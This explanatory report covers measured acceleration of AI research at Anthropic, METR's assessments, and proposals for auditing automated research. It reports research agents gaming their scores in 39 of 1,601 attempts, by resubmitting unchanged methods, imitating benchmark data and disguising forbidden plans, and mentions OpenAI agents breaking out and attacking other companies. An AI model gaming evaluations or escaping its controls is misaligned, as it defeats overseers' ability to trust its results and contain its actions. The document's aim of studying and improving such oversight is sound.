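A company can automate much of its research without making faster progress, so Anthropic also estimates how fast its research is progressing. In a public risk report in August 2026, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains.

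The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

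METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

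METR published its own estimate in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

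Someone who tested only released models could easily have missed this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August. Anthropic had published a factor of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released.

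The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

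METR also warns that its index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR had much more access for the November assessment than for the earlier review. For the earlier review, it received five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the November assessment, METR saw unreleased models' scores, training records, staffing figures and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic still withheld a few items as too sensitive.

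Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion but can't repeat the analysis behind it, so they have to trust METR's judgment. METR did verify Anthropic's account against internal data, but Anthropic supplied that data.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

METR measured the speed of the research, but agents can produce wrong results quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner looked more closely at the research itself in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They asked agents to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for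 about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The score on a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *k* shares and takes the *k*th root. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

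The researchers hid one further benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of those methods. For a separate test, they used Petri, a tool that simulates situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every behaviour in Petri, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

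The comparison with people is much weaker. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing a result. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with independent random errors, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

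The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), according to a monitor built on Claude. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other attempts, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the rate is a minimum, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and nobody knows how many cases it missed.

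The paper reports only the team's own tests, and two of the team's three members were at Anthropic. But its results are easier to check than most from inside an AI company, because the code, benchmarks and small models are public. An outside laboratory could retrain a reported model in about half an hour and test it on new benchmarks.

In the part of the study closest to how companies might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score in a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some of that training, and the score covers only the ten behaviours. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment without access to the early version.

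### What an audit would examine

An auditor could start with a finished model and work backwards. The company would list every change to the model's training data, code and tests since the previous version. The auditor would take all the most important changes and a random sample of the rest, and ask which study supported each change, who or what approved it, and what evidence the approver opened. If a person approved a hundred-page study ten seconds after receiving it, the auditor can conclude that the person didn't read it before approving it.

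Outsiders would then rerun some of the studies and trace their claims to the logs. In Chen and colleagues' study, a random sample of 59 of the 1,601 attempts would include at least one of the known cheats about 75% of the time, and a sample of about 120 would do so 95% of the time. But rerunning the code would not expose most of these cheats. When an agent resubmits an unchanged method, the code itself is sound, and the auditor can see the cheating only in the full list of runs.

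An AI company should keep rejected results along with accepted ones, because the rejected ones can include bad news about safety. Suppose five studies test a new model for deception, and the company releases the model based on the one that found none. The other four might have changed that decision.

Auditors also need the full records and tools that don't make the same mistakes as the researcher. In a small test of DiscoveryAgent, people with an audit agent and the full records found far more of the planted errors than people with only the paper and its code.

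Computing time is the easiest of these to measure, because companies already need records of which jobs use their chips. The auditor could calculate the agents' share by dividing the chip-hours used for experiments that agents designed by all the chip-hours spent on R&D. The auditor could also compare the total with electricity use or cloud bills to look for missing jobs. The rules would have to define how to count an experiment that an agent proposed and a person edited, or companies could change the share by relabelling jobs.

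Even an accurate figure for the agents' share of computing time can understate their influence. The roughly 150 methods for one behaviour in Chen and colleagues' study needed at most about 75 chip-hours of training, very little for a company with many thousands of chips. A method found with so little computing could still change how a flagship model behaves. Computing time is a good warning sign that automation is growing, but the record of approvals is a better guide to how much influence the agents have.

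### The Institute for Progress and California's panel

Current laws require almost none of this. IFP points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models in internal use but require no disclosures specific to automated research. In its view, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken out and attacked other companies.

IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish much more, including how they divide their computing power, how much of it goes to AI-designed experiments, how often people review each type of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Under IFP's proposal, Congress would require openness only about risk management, incidents and the documents that specify how models should behave, and would strengthen whistleblower protection. The panel behind California's November report would go further on computing time,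 CalMatters reports.

| | Institute for Progress | California's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for automated research | Companies disclose it voluntarily | Developers must disclose it |
| Limits on using AI to build AI | A federal centre drafts risk thresholds and levels of human oversight in advance, and nobody has to commit to them | The government may impose limits |
| Who checks | Federal staff placed in companies, and outside evaluators | Auditors licensed, and perhaps assigned, by the state |

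IFP's federal centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it wants Congress to fund with at least $84 million a year.

California's approach to computing time is better than a voluntary system, because under a voluntary system each company can choose how to define the figure and which week to report, and a company with an alarming figure can publish nothing. IFP itself considers the commercial and geopolitical worries about disclosure manageable, which weakens the case for leaving disclosure to the companies. But IFP asks for more useful information than just a computing figure, particularly on how often people review the agents' work. A law could require companies to report both the computing figure and this additional information to the government, and to publish a summary.

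Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues for a lighter duty, in which private auditors would check whether AI companies follow their own published plans. Its author doubts that officials could write good safety standards for these companies today. His model is financial auditing, which he estimates costs listed companies under 0.1% of revenue on average, though he got the figure from an AI agent and checked it only roughly. He has a small stake in an AI insurance business and advises an organisation that promotes AI audits. He also lists ways his proposal could fail, including auditors growing too close to the industry and checks becoming a formality. A company with a weak plan could also pass such an audit by following that plan.

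Companies disagree about how much outside control they want. In September, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Dario Amodei had called for government regulation, while Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured independent evaluators and advisers. Anthropic welcomed the California report's attention to independent evaluation.

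The most serious objection concerns secrecy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks METR worries about. This is a good reason not to publish some details, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a government auditor who is bound to secrecy and has secure premises. A legislature that wanted to see the missing evidence could ask for the full report of about 100 pages that METR gave Anthropic.
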